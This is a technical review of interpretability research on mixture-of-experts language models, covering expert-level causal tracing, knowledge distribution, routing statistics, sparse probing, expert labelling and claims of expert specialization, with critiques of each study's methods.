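Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that locates the parts of a model involved in recalling a fact. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues extended it to individual experts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026). For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured the logit of the true answer, "Virginia", minus that of a false one, "Milan". They then added noise to the tokens that name the road, which reduced this difference. They restored the original output of one MoE layer at the last token position and recorded how much of the difference returned.

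To measure individual experts within a layer, the study computed each expert's contribution as the layer's output with the expert minus its output without it. The routing stayed fixed, and the removed expert's weight was not redistributed. Subtracting an expert's contribution in the noisy run from its contribution in the clean run, then adding the difference to the noisy run, shows how much that expert restores alone. For each model, the study used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert and another 128 to test the choice.

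In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 restored 0.90 logits on average, the most of any layer. Expert 69 in that layer restored 0.46 alone, or 51% of the layer's effect, while other active experts restored about 0.06. Patching in the expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the expert's output is specific to the fact and not a general boost. Lu and colleagues repeated the selection with 25 combinations of data split and threshold, and expert 69 ranked first every time. However, restoring it never made the true answer the model's top prediction. The effect was large for citizenship facts and close to zero for genre facts, though each kind had fewer than ten test cases.

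Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, gave a different result. Restoring layer 19 recovered 0.46 logits, but restoring the best candidate expert alone recovered only 0.10, less than the other active experts did on average. Restoring the selected pair reproduced the layer's effect and beat randomly chosen pairs by 0.30. The effect was harder to pin on a single expert than in Qwen3, even though Mixtral runs fewer experts per token. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 smaller experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones. The two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and the facts that passed the filters, so the comparison can't confirm this.

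The experiment is good evidence that causal tracing works on MoE models once the researcher specifies how to treat routing. The location of the effect did not transfer even between two MoE models, since it was in a single expert in one and a pair of experts in the other. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the mechanism of recall is the same as in dense models, because it has no dense baseline and its expert-level patches cover only the last position in the prompt, which leaves the earlier steps from subject to answer untraced.

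### Are facts more spread out in an MoE model?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, made the direct comparison with a dense model. They used OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight, and the dense OLMo-7B, from the same laboratory. Their attribution score for a neuron is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer when the neuron's output joins the residual stream:

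importance(v) = log p(answer | x + output of v) − log p(answer | x)

In an MoE layer, a neuron's output includes the router's weight for its expert, so a neuron in a low-weighted expert counts for less. The researchers also scored attention heads, masked the highest-scoring components, and tested the models on 906 subject–object pairs, such as capitals and their countries. The table gives the average percentage fall in how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens.

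| Masked components | OLMoE-1B-7B (MoE) | OLMo-7B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring head | 0.06 | 16.46 |
| Ten highest-scoring heads | 9.44 | 50.43 |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47 | 96.19 |

*Deconstructing Pre-training* concludes that sparsity leads a model to distribute knowledge over more components. The number of heads doesn't explain the gap, because ten heads are a larger share of OLMoE's 256 than of OLMo's 1,024. But OLMoE also has half as many layers and trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics among them. The paper acknowledges the difference in training data as a possible confound. Attention is dense in both models, so expert routing can affect the robustness of the heads only indirectly, through what they learn during training or what later layers do with their output.

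Another possible explanation, unrelated to how knowledge is stored, is that the attribution score is worse at finding the important heads in an MoE model, so masking the ten highest-scoring heads does less damage. Searching directly for the ten most damaging heads in each model would help separate the two explanations. A few high-scoring heads may account for much of a behavior in a dense model, but the same ranking may not find such heads in an MoE model. Masking also doesn't test whether the two models use the same algorithm to recall a fact.

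### Can routing statistics replace interventions?

Routing produces a record of which experts ran on which tokens, which dense models don't have. This data is easy to collect, and developers use statistics like these to guess which experts matter least when they prune a model, deleting experts to save memory. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether the guess is right for individual tokens in *From Observation to Intervention*.

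One study ranked the experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by four statistics: how often an expert runs, its average weight when it runs, the size of its activations and how much those activations vary. At five layers per model, the researchers took 200 token positions for each statistic. At each position they removed the highest-ranked active expert, then separately the lowest-ranked one, and compared the increases in prediction error. If a statistic is useful, removing the highest-ranked expert should reliably increase the error more.

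None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic passed Engmann and colleagues' test. The effect size, Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its standard deviation), stayed below 0.23 in all of them. As a control, they ranked experts by the router's weight for the specific token instead of by an average over many tokens. This gave one significant result, d = 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE, and they take this as proof that the test could have detected a real effect.

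The OLMoE control is less decisive than it seems. A combination in Qwen with nearly the same effect size, 0.222, was rejected because a second statistical test did not support it. The same test gives p = 0.019 for the OLMoE control, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. The data rule out a strong relationship between routing statistics and importance, but a sample of 200 positions could have been too small to detect a weak one.

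A further experiment helps explain the null result. In the tested early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts from one layer raised the average error by at most 0.083 nats, which is very little. If nearly all removals are harmless, no statistic can predict which ones do damage. In the last layer, the same removal raised the average error by 0.431 nats, but the median increase was below 0.02. Most of the increase came from a small share of tokens, and error on the worst 5% rose by more than 2.6 nats.

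Other work finds that an expert's importance depends heavily on the token. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies models with a special router design. Removing one expert reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the selected experts with alternative sets of the same size in four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router's preferences matched the usefulness of the sets on tokens that the model predicted with confidence, but were uninformative on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. Counting how often an expert runs therefore cannot replace patching or removal, and a claim about an expert's role in a particular fact requires an intervention on prompts about that fact.

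## Are mixture-of-experts neurons easier to interpret than dense ones?

Theory gives good reason to expect fewer polysemantic neurons in MoE models than in dense ones, and a comparison of twelve language models reports this result. But its method gives the MoE models many more chances to score well, and none of its controls removes that advantage. MoE neurons may well be less polysemantic, but nobody has measured by how much.

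### Why routing should reduce superposition

In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for LaTeX subscripts would run on every token but be useful on very few. Superposition saves capacity by sharing the neuron among several rare features. In an MoE layer, the same neuron uses no computation on tokens that go to other experts, so there is less to gain from sharing it. If each token uses a single expert, neurons in different experts also never run together, so a feature can interfere only with others in its own expert.

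Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this reasoning on toy networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, each representing one feature and usually zero. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, so features are in superposition when their columns overlap. In the MoE version, each expert has its own W and b, and a router picks k experts for each input.

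One experiment compared dense and MoE networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one block, while the MoE networks split them into 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the MoE networks stored fewer as the number of experts rose. The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. So the MoE networks were cleaner partly because they stored fewer features.

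Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduction in superposition to routing sparsity. But the three MoE networks used 25%, 20% and 25% of their experts per input, so the differences among them reflect the number of experts rather than the share in use.

Dense toy networks can show phase changes, in which a small change in how rare or important a feature is abruptly changes whether the network ignores it, gives it its own dimension, or puts it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues reproduced these abrupt changes in dense networks with two or three features. With two or more experts, the transitions were more gradual, and in a middle range of feature sparsity some networks showed a mixture of all three outcomes. A rule that predicts superposition in a dense model from a feature's rarity and importance may therefore fail in an MoE model. However, each expert was as large as the whole dense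 network, so extra capacity could explain part of the difference.

The toy results are weak evidence about individual neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, which isn't the same as one concept per neuron. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

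Routing doesn't guarantee that experts represent features cleanly. In a test with 100 features and ten experts per network, 461 of 1,000 experts trained from ordinary random weights represented no feature cleanly. An MoE network could in principle avoid superposition entirely by having one expert for every possible combination of active features, but for 100 features with ten active at a time, that would take about 17 trillion experts.

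Chaudhari and colleagues are unsure whether their findings transfer to real models. Their features are synthetic and independent of each other, their networks have no attention, and most of their experiments use one expert per input. They also train the networks to reconstruct an input, while a language model learns to predict the next token.

### k-sparse probing in twelve models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, made the comparison in real language models. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons a probe needs in order to recognize a concept. A concept here is a yes-or-no property of a token, such as being inside a LaTeX subscript. For each neuron j, with activation h(j), they computed

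a(j) = | mean of h(j) on tokens with the concept − mean of h(j) on tokens without it |

They trained a probe on only the k neurons with the largest a(j). If a probe on one neuron does about as well as a probe on 64, a single neuron carries most of the readable information about the concept. If the probe's score keeps rising with k, the information is spread over many neurons.

Herbst and colleagues studied six MoE models, six dense models and 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 code concepts and 10 surface properties of text, such as starting with a capital letter. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and they set aside a quarter of the tokens for testing. They trained probes for seven values of k, from 1 to 64, in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models. An expert's probe used only the tokens the router sent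 to that expert. For each concept and k, they reported the best score anywhere in the model.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of the concept's tokens that it finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Herbst and colleagues matched models by the number of parameters used per token. Two of the six pairs are from the same model family (OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-1B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B). The other four pair models from different developers, such as Mixtral 8x7B with Pythia-12B.

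The MoE model scored higher in every pair. The gap was largest at k = 1, where MoE experts often came close to a perfect score, and the MoE model led on nearly every concept in all four categories. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, which has about as many total parameters but uses seven times as many per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than capacity, is the main cause of the advantage.

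Neurons were also easier to interpret in models with sparser routing. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts per token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. The researchers expect the finding to hold in DeepSeek-V3, which was too large for them to test.

### How many chances does each model get?

Taking the best score from anywhere in the model favors models with more neurons and probes to choose from. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, for a total of 1,048,576 neurons. OLMo-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, for a total of 131,072. The number of probes differs even more, because each expert or dense layer supplies one probe for each concept and value of k. The last column of the table assumes that the router spreads a concept's 5,000 tokens evenly.

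| Model | Experts used per token | Neurons | Competing probes | Tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Dense | 131,072 | 16 | 5,000 |
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 352,256 | 32 | 5,000 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | About 625 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 3,670,016 | 256 | About 1,250 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 4,718,592 | 6,144 | About 310 |

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. OLMoE has more scores than OLMo-1B, and they are noisier because each expert has only about 156 test tokens, compared with 1,250 for a layer of OLMo-1B. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 90%, the best of OLMoE's 1,024 probes would score about 97% by chance, and the best of OLMo-1B's 16 would score about 91%.

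This calculation doesn't give the actual bias, because real experts differ in quality and F1 behaves somewhat differently from accuracy. But the average scores in the paper fall roughly between 0.8 and 1, so a bias of a few points would account for much of the gap. The test set doesn't prevent this bias, because the choice of the best expert apparently used the same tokens as the final score. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for making that choice.

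Scoring only the routed tokens creates another problem, because F1 depends on how common the concept is. A probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the tokens have the concept, but 0.95 when 90% of them do. The paper describes balancing the tokens before routing, but not after. If an expert receives mostly LaTeX subscripts, a probe for subscripts can score well even if none of the expert's neurons are informative, because the router has already filtered out most other tokens.

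There is a reasonable case for testing an expert's neurons only on the tokens routed to that expert, since they don't run on any others. But this makes the test different for the two designs, because a dense neuron has to distinguish subscripts from everything else in the sample, while an expert's neuron only has to distinguish them from the other tokens routed to that expert. An expert's neuron that also responds to an unrelated concept will look monosemantic if that concept is rare among those tokens.

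Comparing OLMoE with OLMo-7B doesn't resolve the objection. The two models have roughly equal total parameters, but OLMo-7B has only a third as many neurons and 32 competing probes, compared with OLMoE's 1,024. Their training data also differ.

The trend with routing sparsity has the same weakness. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 24 times as many competing probes as Mixtral and a quarter as many tokens for each, so selection alone would favor the model with sparser routing. Mixtral is also the only model at its level of sparsity, and Herbst and colleagues ran it with weights rounded to 8 bits but ran the others with 16-bit weights.

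In another of their measurements, dozens of experts in the same layer scored within 95% of the best one for some concepts, so a single lucky expert is less likely to be the whole explanation. But this also means that the model has no single neuron for these concepts. A neuron in the best expert detects the concept only on the tokens that expert receives, and other experts handle the rest.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) probes for 20 user preferences, such as a formal or casual style, using about 50,000 tokens per class. It replaces F1 with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tokens with and without the concept, so a probe that always predicts "yes" scores 0.5 however common the concept is. The MoE models still scored higher than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, including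 at k = 1, so class balance is unlikely to explain all of the MoE models' advantage.

Islam and colleagues still chose the best expert by its test score. Their samples are also less informative than they look, because the tokens come from only about 100 queries and every token in a response has the same label. A cleaner test would choose the expert on one set of texts and score it on another. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would show how high the best score gets by chance.

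### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, researchers can interpret the expert as a single unit. That would take much less compute than training a sparse autoencoder for every layer. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to label every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

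One study identified each expert's most important inputs by measuring how much the expert adds to the residual stream at each token, calculated as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. It ranked 32-token text snippets by the highest value at any token and kept the top 40 for each expert. A language model saw 20 of these, along with the tokens whose logits the expert raised most, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. In a separate role, the same model then used the description to distinguish ten of the remaining snippets from ten on which other experts in the layer were active. Most descriptions reached an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

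Many labels describe narrow tasks. Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label got a perfect score. Another OLMoE expert continues chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that an expert carries out a specific operation, which may occur mainly in one subject, rather than specializing in a broad subject or simply detecting particular tokens.

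To support this without labels, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and scored how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer, from 0 (no difference) to 1. The bracket expert scored 0.05 with ten clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. The low score with ten clusters is evidence against the expert specializing in a broad subject. The rise is much weaker evidence that it performs a narrow task, because finer clusters reveal differences that coarse ones hide, whatever the expert does.

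The labels describe only the text to which an expert responds most strongly. An average OLMoE expert processed about 250,000 of the sample's 2 million tokens, but its label and the test of that label both come from 40 snippets. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) looked at routing more broadly and found that the 20 features that best predict an expert's selection fall into about 11 clusters of meaning.

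Some labels fail even on the top snippets, often because they are too narrow. One describes an OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but the expert also responds to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The label identified only a tenth of the positive examples.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict what experts do on new prompts. They wrote 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each prompt had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked the layer's experts by direct contribution to the target's logit.

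In most cases, the expert was among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so nearly any expert the router selects will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if routing were even. The test therefore shows mainly that the labels help predict routing. Herbst and colleagues call the result causal, but they did not remove any experts. Engmann and colleagues found that removing an active expert often makes almost no difference.

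### Do cleaner neurons produce cleaner outputs?

Even if the neurons inside experts are easier to interpret, the vectors that the experts add to the residual stream may not be. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and MoE models on the same data and examined the 768 coordinates of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the stream. They also trained a new design, MoWE, in which each expert writes to only one of those coordinates, whereas every selected expert in a standard MoE model writes to all of them.

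A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. Let r be that rating, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and q the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate. The final score is

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

As a control, the researchers also scored the coordinates after a random rotation, which keeps all the information but replaces the axes.

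| Design | Own description (r) | Borrowed description (q) | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard MoE model looks more interpretable than the dense one only when each model is judged by its own descriptions alone. Comparing these with borrowed descriptions reverses the order, because many of the MoE descriptions are vague enough to fit other coordinates too. In both standard designs, the model's own axes are no easier to describe than random axes.

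This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' results, because they measured neurons inside the experts. But many probes and sparse autoencoders read the residual stream, where Mankash and colleagues found no benefit from sparse routing alone. They scored only one trained model of each design, and the largest has 364 million parameters. MoWE's coordinates were clearer, but its predictions were worse than the standard MoE model's, with an average error of 2.42 nats per token against 2.22, although the standard model had a third more parameters.

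## What do experts in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and similar models specialize in?

Researchers have proposed that experts specialize in broad subjects, in individual tokens and syntax, in narrow tasks, or in bundles of unrelated features, or that a small group of experts handles most of the processing regardless of subject. The answer affects where in an MoE model a mechanism known from a dense model would be, and whether removing one expert would disable it cleanly. The evidence best supports the view that experts are more active for certain languages, subjects and word meanings, but that a typical expert also does a lot of unrelated processing. Claims that there is a dedicated mathematics expert, or a fixed core of experts used for every subject, rest on weaker tests.

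### Do experts divide the work by subject?

According to Lasy and colleagues, Mixtral's developers concluded that routing to experts followed syntax more closely than topic. The developers had compared routing across sources in the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, legal documents and code, and found little difference.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and uses four. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources and calculated, for each expert and source,

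preference = (share of the expert's tokens that come from the source) / (share of all tokens that come from the source)

A value of 1 means no preference. The values clustered around 1 in an early, a middle and a late layer, although some experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near zero and a few very high. The sources are a crude substitute for subjects, so this doesn't rule out experts that specialize in subjects found in several sources.

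The load-balancing method also affects how experts specialize. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares expert load across parts of the Pile in two smaller models, one trained with an auxiliary loss and one with bias adjustment. The model with bias adjustment showed clearer differences between domains. DeepSeek attributes this to the auxiliary loss balancing load within each sequence. Since a sequence usually stays on one subject, the loss pushes that subject's tokens onto all the experts. Bias adjustment balances load only across whole batches, which leaves experts freer to specialize. However, Engmann and colleagues found that load is a poor guide to an expert's importance.

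### Tokens, syntax or meaning?

Before 2025, most evidence suggested that experts specialize in tokens and syntax. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Bechet and Langlais) found experts that specialize in particular parts of speech in six MoE models. The sequence of experts a token passes through predicted its part of speech with high accuracy. Earlier work had found that token identity and position largely determine routing, and *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas) found that context refines it somewhat.

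Lasy and colleagues measured how well token identity predicts which experts a token will use. They made predictions from the token alone, from the token and the one before it, and from SAE features of the residual stream. The table gives F1 averaged over experts.

| Information used | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
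| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

How well tokens predict routing also depends on the layer. In layer 4 of gpt-oss-20b, the two tokens predicted routing almost as well as the SAE features (0.535 against 0.569), but in layer 20 they did far worse than the features (0.411 against 0.789). Someone who studied only early layers, or only OLMoE, could reasonably conclude that experts mostly respond to tokens.

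Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of experts depends on a word's meaning as well as on the word itself in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They studied six models, including two Mixtral models and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. Their first experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound over water. The shared word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. The prompt asked for a definition of the word and supplied the beginning of the answer, up to the word itself.

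The other experiment changed only one word in the sentence "My last show was glorious!", replacing "glorious" with either "splendid", which means nearly the same thing, or "notable", which doesn't. If routing depended only on the token, we wouldn't expect "splendid" to share more experts with "glorious" than "notable" does.

Models with many experts share fewer of them by chance, so Olson and colleagues corrected the overlap:

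score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts the two cases share, k is the number used per token, and N is the number available. Two random selections would share k²/N experts on average, which is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 for Mixtral.

In both experiments and all six models, the overlap was significantly higher when the meaning stayed the same. The difference was largest in the middle layers, and this pattern was clearest in DeepSeek-R1. However, the difference was only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Meaning therefore affects routing, but these experiments give no reason to think that it dominates. The effect tended to grow with model size, although Llama 4 Scout, with only 16 experts per layer, was a strong exception. Six models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of expert count and training.

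This can happen even if the router has learned nothing about meaning. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) note that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar residual stream vectors get similar scores. They argue that this similarity is necessary and sufficient to explain why two inputs use similar experts, and confirm it in five models. On this view, specialization comes from how the model represents its input. A dense model that represents two senses of "carry" along different directions already contains the distinction that an MoE router would use.

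### Languages share experts in the middle layers

The clearest pattern is in how models route different languages. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE on the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. They averaged the routing weights over each sentence's tokens, then measured how far the result diverged from that of the English version.

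The divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in between, most clearly in Qwen3. OLMoE, which was built for English, showed this pattern only for languages it handles fairly well, such as French and Chinese. The models had better reading comprehension in a language when its middle-layer routing was closer to English. The correlation between divergence and reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b's. More training text in a language could both improve comprehension and bring its routing closer to English, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that sharing experts helps.

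Bandarkar and colleagues therefore intervened. They identified mathematics experts by subtracting the share of tokens on which an expert runs in general English text from its share in English mathematics problems, and selecting experts above a threshold. They then boosted these experts in the middle layers while the model solved problems in other languages:

new score = old score + 0.5 · (standard deviation of the layer's router scores)

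In gpt-oss-20b, they instead forced the router to select the chosen experts. The table shows average accuracy (%) on MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems in several languages.

| Model | Boosted experts | Ten other languages, before | After | English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 89.6 | 89.2 |

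Medical questions gave smaller gains of 0.7 to 1.0 points. Results varied a good deal between languages. For example, gpt-oss-20b improved from 52.4% to 62.0% in Swahili, while Qwen3 dropped from 84.8% to 80.4% in Thai. The researchers chose the threshold and strength separately for each model and task, which could account for part of the gains. But applying the same kind of boost slightly outside the middle layers reduced accuracy, which is evidence that the location matters. English scores fell slightly, as one might expect if the router already uses these experts about as much as it should in English.

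The study also reports that no expert specialized in both a task and other languages at thresholds of 0.3 or higher. It presents this as striking evidence that the models separate language from thought, but the numbers are too small for such a strong conclusion. Qwen3 has 22 boosted mathematics experts among the 3,584 experts in the targeted layers, so a second, unrelated set would more likely than not share none of them unless it contained over a hundred experts.

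*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also found structured routing, with related languages using similar experts. Widely used languages relied on shared experts, while languages with little training text depended more on exclusive ones and performed worse. Steering middle-layer routing toward the shared experts again improved performance.

### Is there a mathematics expert?

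Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer yes for all ten models they tested, which range from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They first rank the tokens in a set of questions by how strongly each affects the model's prediction error, and call the top share "domain-specific" and the rest "common". Each expert then gets a score:

score = P(expert runs on this subject) · [P(token is domain-specific | expert runs) − P(token is common | expert runs)]

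Multiplying the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert by three improved every tested model's performance on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, with gains between 3% and 45%.

The score doesn't compare one subject with another, so an expert that processes the most influential tokens in history, law and mathematics alike would score as well as a mathematics specialist. The reported test also lacks a control in which the researchers boost a random expert, so the gains can't be attributed to specialization.

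Follow-up tests by Do and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. In gpt-oss-20b, the unmodified model answered 76.4% of biology questions correctly. Boosting the 20 highest-scoring experts raised this to 78.7%, but boosting only the top five or ten reduced it to about 73.5%. Multiplying the weights of the 20 experts by 0.1, which should weaken them, gave 77.0%. If the highest-scoring experts held the model's biology knowledge, boosting them should help most and weakening them should lower accuracy.

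Steering raised gpt-oss-120b's chemistry score from 50.2% to 79.2%, one of the larger gains, but it may have done so by helping the model finish its answers rather than by improving its chemistry. The unmodified model scored 82.4% in physics, so it probably already knew enough chemistry to score above 50.2%. Do and colleagues also describe a case in which the unmodified gpt-oss-20b got stuck in a loop of numerical guesses and the steered version didn't. Bandarkar and colleagues, who selected experts by comparing subjects, found no gain in English-language mathematics from boosting them.

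### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They grouped the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test into nine domains and recorded the routing of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer they looked for experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains. From these they selected the ones with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation, and called this group a standing committee.

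The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight. On average, the sets of top experts for two domains overlapped by 87%, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either set. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had such committees even though it has two shared experts, which designers add to take over common work.

The study's main finding is that the router selected nearly the same experts in every domain. Its two measures of concentration are close to what that alone would produce. Four experts carried 70.5% of the routing weight in a model that uses six routed experts per token. They would carry 66.7% if the router always selected them and weighted all six equally. The study also gives OLMoE a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of 0.896. A layer that always used the same eight of its 64 experts equally would have a coefficient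 of 1 − 8/64 = 0.875.

That finding depends on which token's routing the researchers recorded. By default, they used only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few words, and a token such as a final colon may well use the same experts after a law question as after a chemistry question. Bandarkar and colleagues decided against using the last token because routing varies strongly with a token's type and position.

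In a supplementary test on 1,000 web passages in ten languages, the study again found committees of one to four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but most of their members differed from those found on MMLU. In the 14 layers for which the study lists members on both datasets, eight of the 28 members of the web-text committees also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer. Two unrelated selections would have about one member in common. Some experts therefore recur, but a core that serves every kind of text should have changed much less.

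Wang, Xu and colleagues also masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to 36–38%. These effects are large compared with those Engmann and colleagues found in OLMoE, where removing most of the active experts from a layer often changes little. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the masked model had lost more than subject knowledge and may no longer have been able to answer in the right form. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare this with masking random experts or equally busy ones outside the committee.

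It remains plausible that a core group of experts handles grammar and framing while other experts add subject knowledge. In a small case study, words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly activated the same core experts, while technical terms were spread over many experts. Testing this idea properly would require routing data from every token position and a matched masking control.

### Bundles of unrelated features

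Lasy and colleagues point out that text contains far more fine-grained topics, constructions and patterns, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts. Each expert must therefore serve many micro-domains. If these are similar, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, the expert has a coherent domain. According to the superposed specialization hypothesis, they are mostly dissimilar, so an expert resembles a polysemantic neuron on a larger scale.

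The first of two arguments for why an expert would specialize in unrelated micro-domains is based on superposition. Features interfere less if they rarely occur together. An expert can apply one transformation to C++ code and another to recipes with little risk of confusion, because few tokens need both. Related micro-domains often occur together, so they would compete for the same neurons.

The other argument is that a load-balancing penalty spreads each subject's tokens over all the experts if a training batch contains only a few subjects. DeepSeek's comparison of balancing methods supports this, since expert use differed less between domains when the penalty applied within each sequence. It's less clear that the argument applies to OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and so probably cover many subjects. The effect would be stronger if the training software calculated the penalty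 separately on smaller parts of each batch.

To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues took, for each expert, the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The table gives the average number of clusters that an expert's 20 features covered.

| Case | Clusters |
|---|---|
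| One coherent domain | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| Random features, clusters of equal size | about 16.6 |

These numbers are strong evidence against an expert having one narrow topic. They are weaker evidence against an expert specializing in a broad domain, since a subject such as mathematics could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. They also show some coherence, because both models' values are about a third of the way from the random value to the value for a single cluster. If the clusters differ in size, however, the true random value is below 16.6, and the models are closer to random than they appear.

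The way Lasy and colleagues selected features may also have affected the counts. They assigned each feature to at most one expert, preferring the one for which it mattered most. But gpt-oss-20b selects four experts for every token, and OLMoE eight, so one feature can help select several experts at once. If four experts all respond to programming features, the rule divides those features among them, and each expert's list of 20 fills up with weaker features that may have nothing to do with programming. This would raise the number of clusters and make the experts look less coherent. The rule could also have the opposite effect, by removing generic features that many experts share. Counting the clusters again without the rule would show which effect is larger.

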